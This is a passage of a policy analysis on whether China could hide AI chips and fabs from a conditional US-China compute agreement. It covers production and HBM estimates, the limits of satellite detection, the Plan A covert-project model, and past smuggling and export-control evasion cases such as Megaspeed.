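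For the hidden fab, they rely on the narrow supply chain. They think tracking key machines, especially the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, would probably make secret production infeasible for years. They also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of people who know how to design and make such chips. The argument about machines is weaker for China than for the world as a whole, because SMIC has made Ascend processors with older lithography machines that Chinese fabs already own in large numbers.

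Scher and Thiergart want strong multilateral export controls on chipmaking equipment, partly because there would be fewer places to inspect if fewer countries made chips. But a conditional deal might reward China by relaxing those same controls. If the reward were HBM or finished chips instead, negotiators could leave the equipment controls in place and keep the number of inspection sites down.

Baker and colleagues would check the location and ownership of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. They treat tracking as one of several independent ways to rule out hidden clusters. Another is to build chips that block forbidden work, but they point out that this also depends on first finding the fabs, so that every new chip has the lock. Another problem they list, confirming that a finished chip matches its approved design, bears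 directly on Chinese production. Inspectors would scan the circuits of a sample and compare them with the design files, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large processor.

Baker and colleagues also argue that verification is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose inspectors had a 60% chance of catching a diverted production line and a 70% chance of catching disabled features, but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden fab. Beijing would face about a 10% risk of detection if it could afford the hidden fab. The expense might push it towards a riskier route, an exception they allow for. Even so, a government that spent its whole inspection budget on declared fabs would be less secure than it thought.

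Harack and colleagues focus mainly on data centres. They consider agreements to share AI chips about as verifiable today as earlier deals over sensitive technology, such as civilian nuclear energy, provided the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. That assessment fits a reward of finished chips, but has little bearing on the Chinese chips those imports would free for other work. They also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres would need checking too. They think satellites and spies can reveal the broad shape of a country's computing and power infrastructure, but can't reliably show what the computers are doing.

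The three proposals mostly complement one another. For a deal about Chinese production, Scher and Thiergart's order seems right, because inspectors who don't know how many chips left the fab can't use a registry or a monitored data centre to work out how many are missing. Beijing would probably resist fab inspection most, so the table separates a deal with declarations and remote attestation alone from one that also gives inspectors access.

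| Route | Simple ban | Conditional deal without inspection | Conditional deal with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted production at a known fab | Outsiders can see that the fab is working but have no declared output to compare; a chip they obtain is clear evidence if China accepted the ban | Foreign HBM sales can expose a large surplus; claims of poor yield can explain away a smaller one | Counts of wafers, rejects, HBM and packages leave a narrower gap, which widens as China makes more of its own HBM |
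| Hidden fab | Only intelligence can find it | Only intelligence can find it, but its absence from the declaration proves the violation | Inspectors can demand a visit to a suspected site if the deal allows it, and a refusal is itself a breach |
| Missing or inactive features | The ban requires no features, so there is nothing to test | Remote checks find declared chips that cannot sign; they miss unlisted chips and features that work only when tested | Random samples, surprise visits and continuous records find most cases in declared data centres; unlisted chips elsewhere still escape |

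## Estimates of how many chips China could hide

China can't hide more chips than it makes or buys, and it makes few compared with the United States, so a covert project would be hard to supply for now. But its output is growing, and it already has chips and unfinished processors that it could hide without building a secret fab.

### What China makes

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, collects several estimates of AI chip production in 2025. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans put the figure at 300,000 to 400,000. Another estimate was that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that become processors, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

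For 2026, McGuire assumes one million Huawei chips in a middle case and two million in an aggressive one. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, according to an unconfirmed Bloomberg report cited in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 accelerators. Adding these two targets together would be a mistake because both companies depend on the same SMIC production lines and are short of the same memory.

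Chip counts also overstate China's computing power, because its chips are less powerful. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed in low-precision arithmetic by the H100's. Peak speed leaves out memory and networking, which often limit a chip's performance. The 910C's peak speed is close to the H100's, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well. At that rate, 600,000 of them would equal about 360,000 H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

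Estimates of China's output as a share of American output vary less than estimates of the number of chips it makes. IFP, an American think tank, expected Chinese output to be 1–2% of US production in 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and McGuire's aggressive case comes to 4%. McGuire and IFP were arguing against selling China better chips, so they had a reason to stress its weakness, but China would still be far behind if its output were double their estimates.

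Some of the 2025 forecasts already look too pessimistic. McGuire relied on a Huawei roadmap that scheduled the Ascend 960 for late 2027. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei now expects to have one version, the 960DT, ready in the first quarter of 2027. The earlier launch date doesn't show how many of these chips Huawei can make.

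### Memory or wafers

Analysts disagree about which input is scarcest. Epoch AI says it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its estimate for 2026 already includes stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in 2026 that ChangXin had not reached mass production of HBM, which left China with almost no domestic supply.

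That had not changed by late November, when *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume. But Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. It might come from a small domestic plant, an old stockpile or a foreign supplier. Outsiders already can't trace part of the supply of HBM, the input that would be most useful for checking a Chinese declaration.

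Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, treat SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. (The nanometre figure is a label for a manufacturing generation, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones.) TrendForce, a market research firm, says that most of China's leading AI chip designers use the same SMIC process, called N+2. It estimates yields on the more advanced N+3 and N+4 at around 20%, and sees little room for SMIC to expand while it struggles to import equipment and spare parts.

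SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about SMIC. It conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of this capacity went to Ascend dies, SMIC could make tens of millions a year.

Both views can be right about different companies. Huawei is SMIC's most important AI customer and also obtained nearly three million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so it runs out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) first. A smaller designer with no such reserve has to wait for wafers. A covert project ordered by Beijing would be more like Huawei, since the government could give it priority at SMIC but could not allocate more HBM than was available. HBM is therefore probably the main limit on a covert project today.

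China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should ease. Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, reports that high prices for ordinary memory have given ChangXin more money to expand into HBM. Epoch AI expects the gap in memory supply to narrow by 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's chips would hold China back more than memory supply. That change would come sooner if China received foreign HBM as a reward under the deal.

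### What a diverted chip costs

While memory and wafers are scarce, each chip China hides leaves one fewer for other buyers. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). If SMIC made wafers for a covert project, it would have to turn away a customer, or Huawei would have to deliver fewer chips to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which would notice.

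A hidden stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 17,000 Ascend 910C chips, or nearly 3% of the 600,000 that Huawei planned for 2026. A stock of 100,000 would take 167,000 chips, or 28%. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei makes four million Ascend chips in 2027. If those chips performed about as well as the 910C, the same two stocks would take 0.4% and 4% of that year's output.

As production grows, the same percentage error would also let China hide more chips. If inspectors could check output to within 3%, China could hide 18,000 chips out of 600,000, equal to about 11,000 H100s. Out of four million, it could hide 120,000, equal to about 72,000 H100s. Inspection would have to become more precise every year to keep the possible hidden stock the same size.

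Scarcity is a weaker safeguard if Beijing expects secret computing to decide a contest with the United States, because it would then accept delays at Alibaba. But SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, against about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. If China began diverting new wafers a year before a deal, only those started in the first four months would be finished when the deal began. Most of the hidden stock would have to come from chips that already existed or were already in production.

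China could also hide unfinished dies. If Huawei made 1.5 million dies in 2025 and finished at most 300,000 chips, it had at least 900,000 dies left over, because each 910C contains two. With enough HBM, Huawei could turn those into 450,000 chips, equivalent to about 270,000 H100s. It may have used many of the dies since, and some may be faulty. But storing dies requires no cleanroom and little power, and a declaration that covered only finished chips would not include them.

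### A secret fab and a known one

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), researchers at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to hold for the next few years. They also point out that few firms make the most important inputs. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make HBM, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

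These bottlenecks apply much more to Nvidia's chips than to Huawei's Ascend chips, which SMIC makes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The House committee reports that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. It also cites a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs were using second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production. The committee wants tighter export controls, so it has reason to emphasise the gaps in them. A covert project could use weaker chips than Nvidia's, so the argument about frontier chips doesn't rule out a secret fab for Ascends.

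Such a fab might not need to be very big. Suppose China wanted to add 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, which would take about 333,000 working dies. If a wafer has room for 60 dies and 40% of them work, the fab would need to process about 1,200 wafers a month. At a 20% yield, which is more likely on a new line, it would need about 2,300. SemiAnalysis's estimate for all of SMIC's advanced lines in 2026 is 60,000 a month.

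Even a small fab needs nearly every kind of machine that a large one does, along with a cleanroom, very pure water, a steady supply of chemicals, and engineers who already know the process. Most of those engineers work at SMIC, where colleagues would notice if a few hundred left. A secret 7-nanometre fab seems unlikely at present, mainly because of the people and machines it would need. Building one would become easier as more Chinese companies learned the process and Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones.

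China has temporarily kept at least one large chipmaking project out of public view. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers, including former ASML staff, had built a prototype EUV machine months earlier in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government wanted it to produce them by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A prototype in one laboratory is much easier to hide than a fab with regular deliveries and hundreds of staff, so the report is weak evidence that China could hide a fab. It is better evidence that outsiders may learn late about the machines a future fab would use.

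China may not need its own EUV machines to make many more chips. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, describes an almost frenzied expansion of Chinese fabs to bring the most important processes under national control.

Diverting output from a known fab would be far easier than building a secret one. The 1,200 wafers a month in the example above are about 2% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. The fab's machines, staff and deliveries would already have an innocent explanation, so China would only have to hide some paperwork and the destination of some shipments.

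Other Chinese fabs are publicly known but poorly understood. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs whose ownership is unclear and whose combined output could exceed that of comparable SMIC lines today. SemiAnalysis says that export controls do not cover all of Huawei's fabs. According to the House committee, Huali Microelectronics is preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai with equipment from unidentified suppliers. TrendForce reports that Hua Hong, which used to make only older types of chip, is also moving into advanced production.

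Journalists and analysts discovered all of these fabs, which suggests that large fabs are hard to keep secret, although the reports would not include a fab that nobody had found. Outsiders know much less about what these fabs produce than about where they are. American officials need Beijing's permission to check where exported equipment has gone. The House committee quotes a congressional letter saying that such visits can take months to arrange and that Chinese security officers escort the inspectors.

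### Finding the chips once they run

Hidden chips need a building and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a data centre must be for nobody to find it. They start with data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

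Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is less reliable for China. Alibaba could own a chip on the list and still move it to a secret site, and Epoch AI's separate survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips. If a Chinese fab had made more chips than analysts believe, the 20.2 million would not include the extra ones.

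Satellites can find the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. The machines fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

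The 10-megawatt threshold is based largely on one test of a classifier, a program Joshua Clymer built to sort sites into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show that small sites can't be detected. A program that could find half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Finding every large site also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would wrongly flag in a country the size of China. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

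The test also involved no deliberate hiding. A government could put the machines underground or inside a factory that already gives off a lot of heat. Electricity records would help only a little, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power day and night, and a covert site could generate its own. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody conceals them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

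China could spread a larger stock of chips over many sites, but each site would add to the risk of discovery. If outsiders had a 5% chance a year of finding any one site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would have a 54% chance of finding at least one of 15 such sites. If China instead split the same stock among 150 sites of 10,000, each with a 1% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 78%. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that discoveries are independent. In practice, one defector from the ministry running the programme might expose every site.

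### The covert-project model behind Plan A

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that, under Plan A, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its model assumes that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the deal begins, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the proposal, adds that the plan allows one to two years to develop the verification technology and assumes about ten years before computing power that nobody can track becomes feasible.

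Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. At that total, the 80% range for the number China could hide would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Readers discussing the plan online cited a median of 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the world total, which does not account for the chance that the United States later detects the covert project. In the scenario, China's covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25%.

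These amounts are large compared with what China has now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. The model's median would be three-quarters of that total. At the planned 2026 production rate for the 910C, Huawei would need more than four years to make that many, even if it sold none.

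Growth by 2029 would make it easier for China to hide the median of 1.5 million chips, but probably not from its own production alone. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make only 1% as much computing power as Nvidia if it had only Chinese memory. In that case, if Nvidia had made all 200 million chips, Huawei would have made the equivalent of 2 million. China would have to hide three-quarters of everything Huawei had ever made, and customers would notice the missing chips. The median therefore seems to require a lot of foreign memory or a large stock of foreign chips. If so, a baseline count of the Nvidia chips in China would do more to limit a covert project in the late 2020s than a search for secret fabs.

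The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects, remains very uncertain, and thinks more work could improve the model considerably. The range also depends on what counts as unambiguous evidence. American intelligence agencies might strongly suspect a project of a million chips but be unable to prove it to an ally or a panel. If the United States could suspend a memory delivery on strong suspicion, China could safely hide fewer chips than the model estimates.

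These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that one site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips today, while the AI Futures Project estimates a whole country's hidden stock in a world with many more chips. Fifteen sites hiding 100,000 chips each would match the project's median estimate. The two studies also differ in what they assume about how reliable monitoring would be. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and a deal over Chinese chips would depend on those checks.

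### What a hidden stock could do

Several proposed treaties would ban AI training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set this limit at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The table assumes that an H100 can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of that on average. The power figures are for H100s, and Ascend chips would probably need more power.

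| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | Roughly how many 910Cs | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 1 MW | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 167,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 830,000 | 500 MW | 14 hours | 2 months |
| 1,500,000 | 2.5 million | 1,500 MW | 5 hours | 19 days |

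If a deal set a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a secret stock of 10,000 chips would be a concern, because it could pass the limit in a month and satellites might miss it if China concealed it. With a limit of 10²⁷, the same stock would need eight years, so inspectors could concentrate on stocks of 100,000 chips or more. The estimated times for the largest stocks are too short, because spreading a training run over many secret sites would slow it down, as would the faults that are common in clusters of that size.

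Better training methods would shorten all of these times. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, then two years from now 10,000 chips could do what 90,000 can do today. This assumes that the covert project learns the new methods, which Plan A's open research would make easier.

The advantage from a hidden stock also depends on how much computing power everyone else has. In the Plan A scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research. They outnumber a covert project's 500,000 by 200 to 1, and the project doesn't reach superintelligence until the 2040s. One reader asked why this would take more than ten years when an open race would have taken about one and most of the methods were public. The reply was that computing power drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. That may be right, but the result then depends heavily on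 how much progress comes from computing power rather than ideas, which researchers still dispute.

The same hidden stock would be much more dangerous if the world had instead dismantled most of its AI chips. A member of the AI Futures Project said that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a lot in that scenario. A deal that let both countries keep building declared chips would make a small hidden stock less useful for winning a race. It would do less to reduce the stock's value for breaking into computer networks or analysing intelligence, since those might require only enough chips to run a good model in secret.

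## The record of concealment under chip export controls

Chinese companies have already used some of these ways of hiding chips in their four years of getting around American export controls, and outsiders have slowly pieced together part of what they did. None of this broke a Chinese promise, since Beijing never accepted the controls, and Epoch AI points out that selling a restricted chip isn't illegal inside China. But the cases show that Chinese organisations are able and willing to hide purchases and production from foreigners.

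### Dies from Taiwan and memory in storage

The largest known deception involved TSMC, which American rules have barred since 2020 from making advanced chips for Huawei. Huawei got them anyway, apparently by having other Chinese companies place the orders. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) name Sophgo, a chip designer linked to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, and blame TSMC's weak vetting of customers. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The scheme came to light in October 2024, after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend processor. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo. It is less clear when the orders began.

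That same month, Patel and colleagues estimated that the scheme involved thousands of wafers, which they considered a low volume compared with SMIC's own production of Ascend dies. The later count of nearly three million dies would require about 50,000 wafers, at 60 dies per wafer. Analysts therefore seem to have underestimated the scheme even after they knew it existed. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so Huawei could make nearly 1.5 million chips from them, equivalent in practice to about 900,000 H100s, if it could get enough memory.

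TechInsights made its discovery because Huawei sold the chips and one reached a laboratory. Chips for a covert project would never go on sale. If Huawei had put every TSMC die into a secret data centre, investigators would have had to start from TSMC's order books, which listed the customer under a different name.

Huawei's stockpiling of HBM involved less deception. The United States did not restrict HBM sales to China until December 2024, so earlier purchases were legal. Companies also rarely publish their inventories, which is partly why outsiders still can't trace Huawei's supply. A deal would need to count such stocks at the start, without treating them as a sign of bad faith.

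### Neighbouring fabs

Two of SMIC's fabs stand side by side, and an automated overhead track carries wafers between them. One is on the US Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to serve it. The other officially makes only older kinds of chip and can import most of the machines that its neighbour can't. The buildings are in plain view, but it is unclear which wafers the imported machines process. Patel and colleagues think it obvious that the two fabs share equipment, but they infer this from the track and cite nobody who saw it happen. A chip deal could avoid this dispute by treating connected buildings as one fab, regardless of the company's paperwork.

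Patel and colleagues also describe a much larger network of fabs and suppliers that they believe Huawei controls with state support. They estimate that the network spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half the equipment came from American companies. Many of its firms were not on the Entity List. One of them, Pengjin High-Tech, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips.

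Outsiders learned of this network fairly quickly. Bloomberg reported on it in 2023, about a year after the spending began, and Nikkei Asia and a US congressional committee added details. Patel and colleagues studied it using satellite images, corporate ownership records and the equipment makers' accounts. But Washington had not listed many of the firms by late 2024. Patel and colleagues were arguing for tighter controls. The term "Huawei's network" may also cover anything from a subsidiary to a friendly supplier.

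Huawei has been open about its aim of semiconductor self-sufficiency. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The companies have reason to hide their membership in this network because the United States may cut off any firm it links to Huawei. A conditional deal that rewarded declared fabs would remove much of that reason, so a fab that still went undeclared would look more suspicious than it does now.

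ChangXin got around the export controls without a hidden building. The 2022 controls covered its most advanced ordinary memory because its circuits were spaced 18 nanometres apart. In 2023 Washington changed how it calculated that figure, and the same process fell just outside the limit. ChangXin also renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. If a chip deal used a similar label to define which chips it covered, Chinese firms could make small changes to stay outside the deal without violating it.

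The best-known surprise came in late August 2023, when Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro without saying what processor it used. Within days, TechInsights took one apart and found the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC had made on its 7-nanometre process. Many people in Washington had thought the controls would prevent this. SMIC must have started the wafers months earlier to have enough chips for a large launch, and it had kept the work quiet even though the fab itself was well known.

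The chip in Huawei's phone should have surprised people less than it did. TechInsights had found a simple 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, so specialists knew that the process existed. They did not know that SMIC could use it to make a complicated chip in the quantities needed for a phone. A teardown can identify the process used to make a chip, but it can't show how many others the fab made. Huawei also chose when to reveal the chip, by putting the phone on sale.

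### Counting smuggled chips

Smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, though estimates of how many are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model thousands of times with different guesses for each unknown to produce a range of results. The model includes two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company outside China, order chips in bulk and re-export some of them.

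Grunewald and Fist cite six news outlets that found evidence of large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. Sellers described relabelling shipments as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which together implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips without having them.

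Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 combines two estimates of the same flow. The first uses public allegations of chips being diverted from legal trade, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI adjusts this total down for claims that may be false and up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle of those ranges, such as 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, would give 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers bring in without a middleman. Over both years, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

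The two methods roughly agree, which is mildly reassuring. Epoch AI's totals are also close to earlier ones, but this is less reassuring because Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales mostly from Grunewald and Fist, and ChinaTalk's estimate also builds on theirs. Two cases, the Megaspeed affair and one involving the American server maker Super Micro Computer, make up nearly 90% of the computing power in the public allegations, and no court has ruled on either.

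In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that they allegedly diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, and that the indictment does not name the company. Epoch AI's account of the indictment describes a front company that ordered far more servers than it could store or use. Comparing its orders with its floor space would have raised suspicion. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the defendants allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits. False serial numbers could similarly fool an inspector who only reads labels. US officials had put shipments to the front company on hold long before the charges became public, so they may know about other schemes that outside researchers can't count.

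The most important number in Epoch AI's first method is the share of smuggling that has been detected, for which it uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, though a note to the same study gives 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured this share for chips, and Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the true total would be 1.3 million at a 10% detection rate, 520,000 at 25%, and about 160,000 at 80%. More known cases could mean more smuggling or better policing, and it is impossible to tell which from the cases alone.

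Trade statistics offer a partial check. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap may not all be smuggling, since some servers may hold no restricted chips and countries often record goods that pass through a third port differently. It may also include chips already in the allegations, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

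Individual shipments are harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came from little-known suppliers as part of much larger contracts, but the buyers' own procurement records named them.

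Much of this evidence exists because people in China did not need to hide from their own government. Customs officers recorded the servers, universities published their contracts and sellers advertised online. But Beijing would want to keep a covert project under a chip deal out of such records. Even if somebody could measure the detection rate for smuggling, it may be a poor guide to the chance of finding a state programme.

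DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s, which it could buy legally for a time. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that DeepSeek and its parent company had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including at least 10,000 H100s, which nobody could legally sell to China. As CSIS notes, a company with H100s would have reason to conceal them. The analyst Ben Thompson argued that DeepSeek's methods support its account, because many of them suit chips with slow connections between them, like the H800. DeepSeek therefore probably used many H800s, but it could also have had H100s.

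### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the closest thing to a real test of checking chip imports against an on-site count. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000, or 37% of the total, might have been in storage, in transit, at sites that Nvidia did not visit, or in China. In its model, Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them were diverted.

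Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers (China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026)). Nvidia has called the smuggling claims "debunked", and China's embassy called them groundless smears. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

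Since then, the evidence has come to look worse for Megaspeed. Early in 2026, Indonesian police raided a subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty server racks but no processors (Soeriaatmadja, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). In late November, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, 2026). The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte then said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*, 2026). A manufacturer's delivery records can show who first bought a machine, but not everyone who handled it afterwards.

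None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips. On 25 November the Commerce Department added it and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion but not alleging that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told Congress on 1 December that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". He had once been certain that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China, but little of that certainty remained, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). In a separate case that November, prosecutors charged a Chinese national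 in connection with 917 smuggled servers (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

The count exposed a very large discrepancy between imports and installed machines. A year later, there is still no agreed explanation, even though the sites were in countries whose governments let inspectors in. Under a chip deal, a similar dispute could last just as long unless the owner had a fixed deadline for presenting the missing chips.

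### When Washington allowed sales

The United States has also tried allowing sales of limited chips to China. This is the closest thing so far to a conditional deal, though only a loose parallel because China gave nothing in return. It might still show whether buyers stop smuggling when they have a legal alternative.

The October 2022 rules blocked only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. Nvidia got under the second limit by blowing tiny fuses on finished A100s, which permanently slowed their connections, and sold them in China as the A800. It followed with the H800, a slightly redesigned H100. According to CSIS, American officials had expected a new chip to take years, and they did not close the gap until October 2023. The A800 shows that chips from the same production line can leave the factory with different functions working. A Chinese manufacturer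 might use a similar step to disable a governance feature on some of its chips, and an inspector who compared only the circuit designs would see no difference.

The Information, cited by CSIS, reported that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was much weaker for training. China bought about $18 billion worth, equal to around 220,000 H100s, before Washington required a licence in April 2025. Over $1 billion worth of AI chips reportedly entered China illegally in the following three months. Washington relented in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

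President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, and a rule in January 2026 set the conditions. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before shipment, and buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes. Applications that met the conditions would get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The test could confirm the type of chip being exported but could not track its location after shipment.

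| Period | Strongest Nvidia chip China could buy | What is known about smuggling |
|---|---|---|
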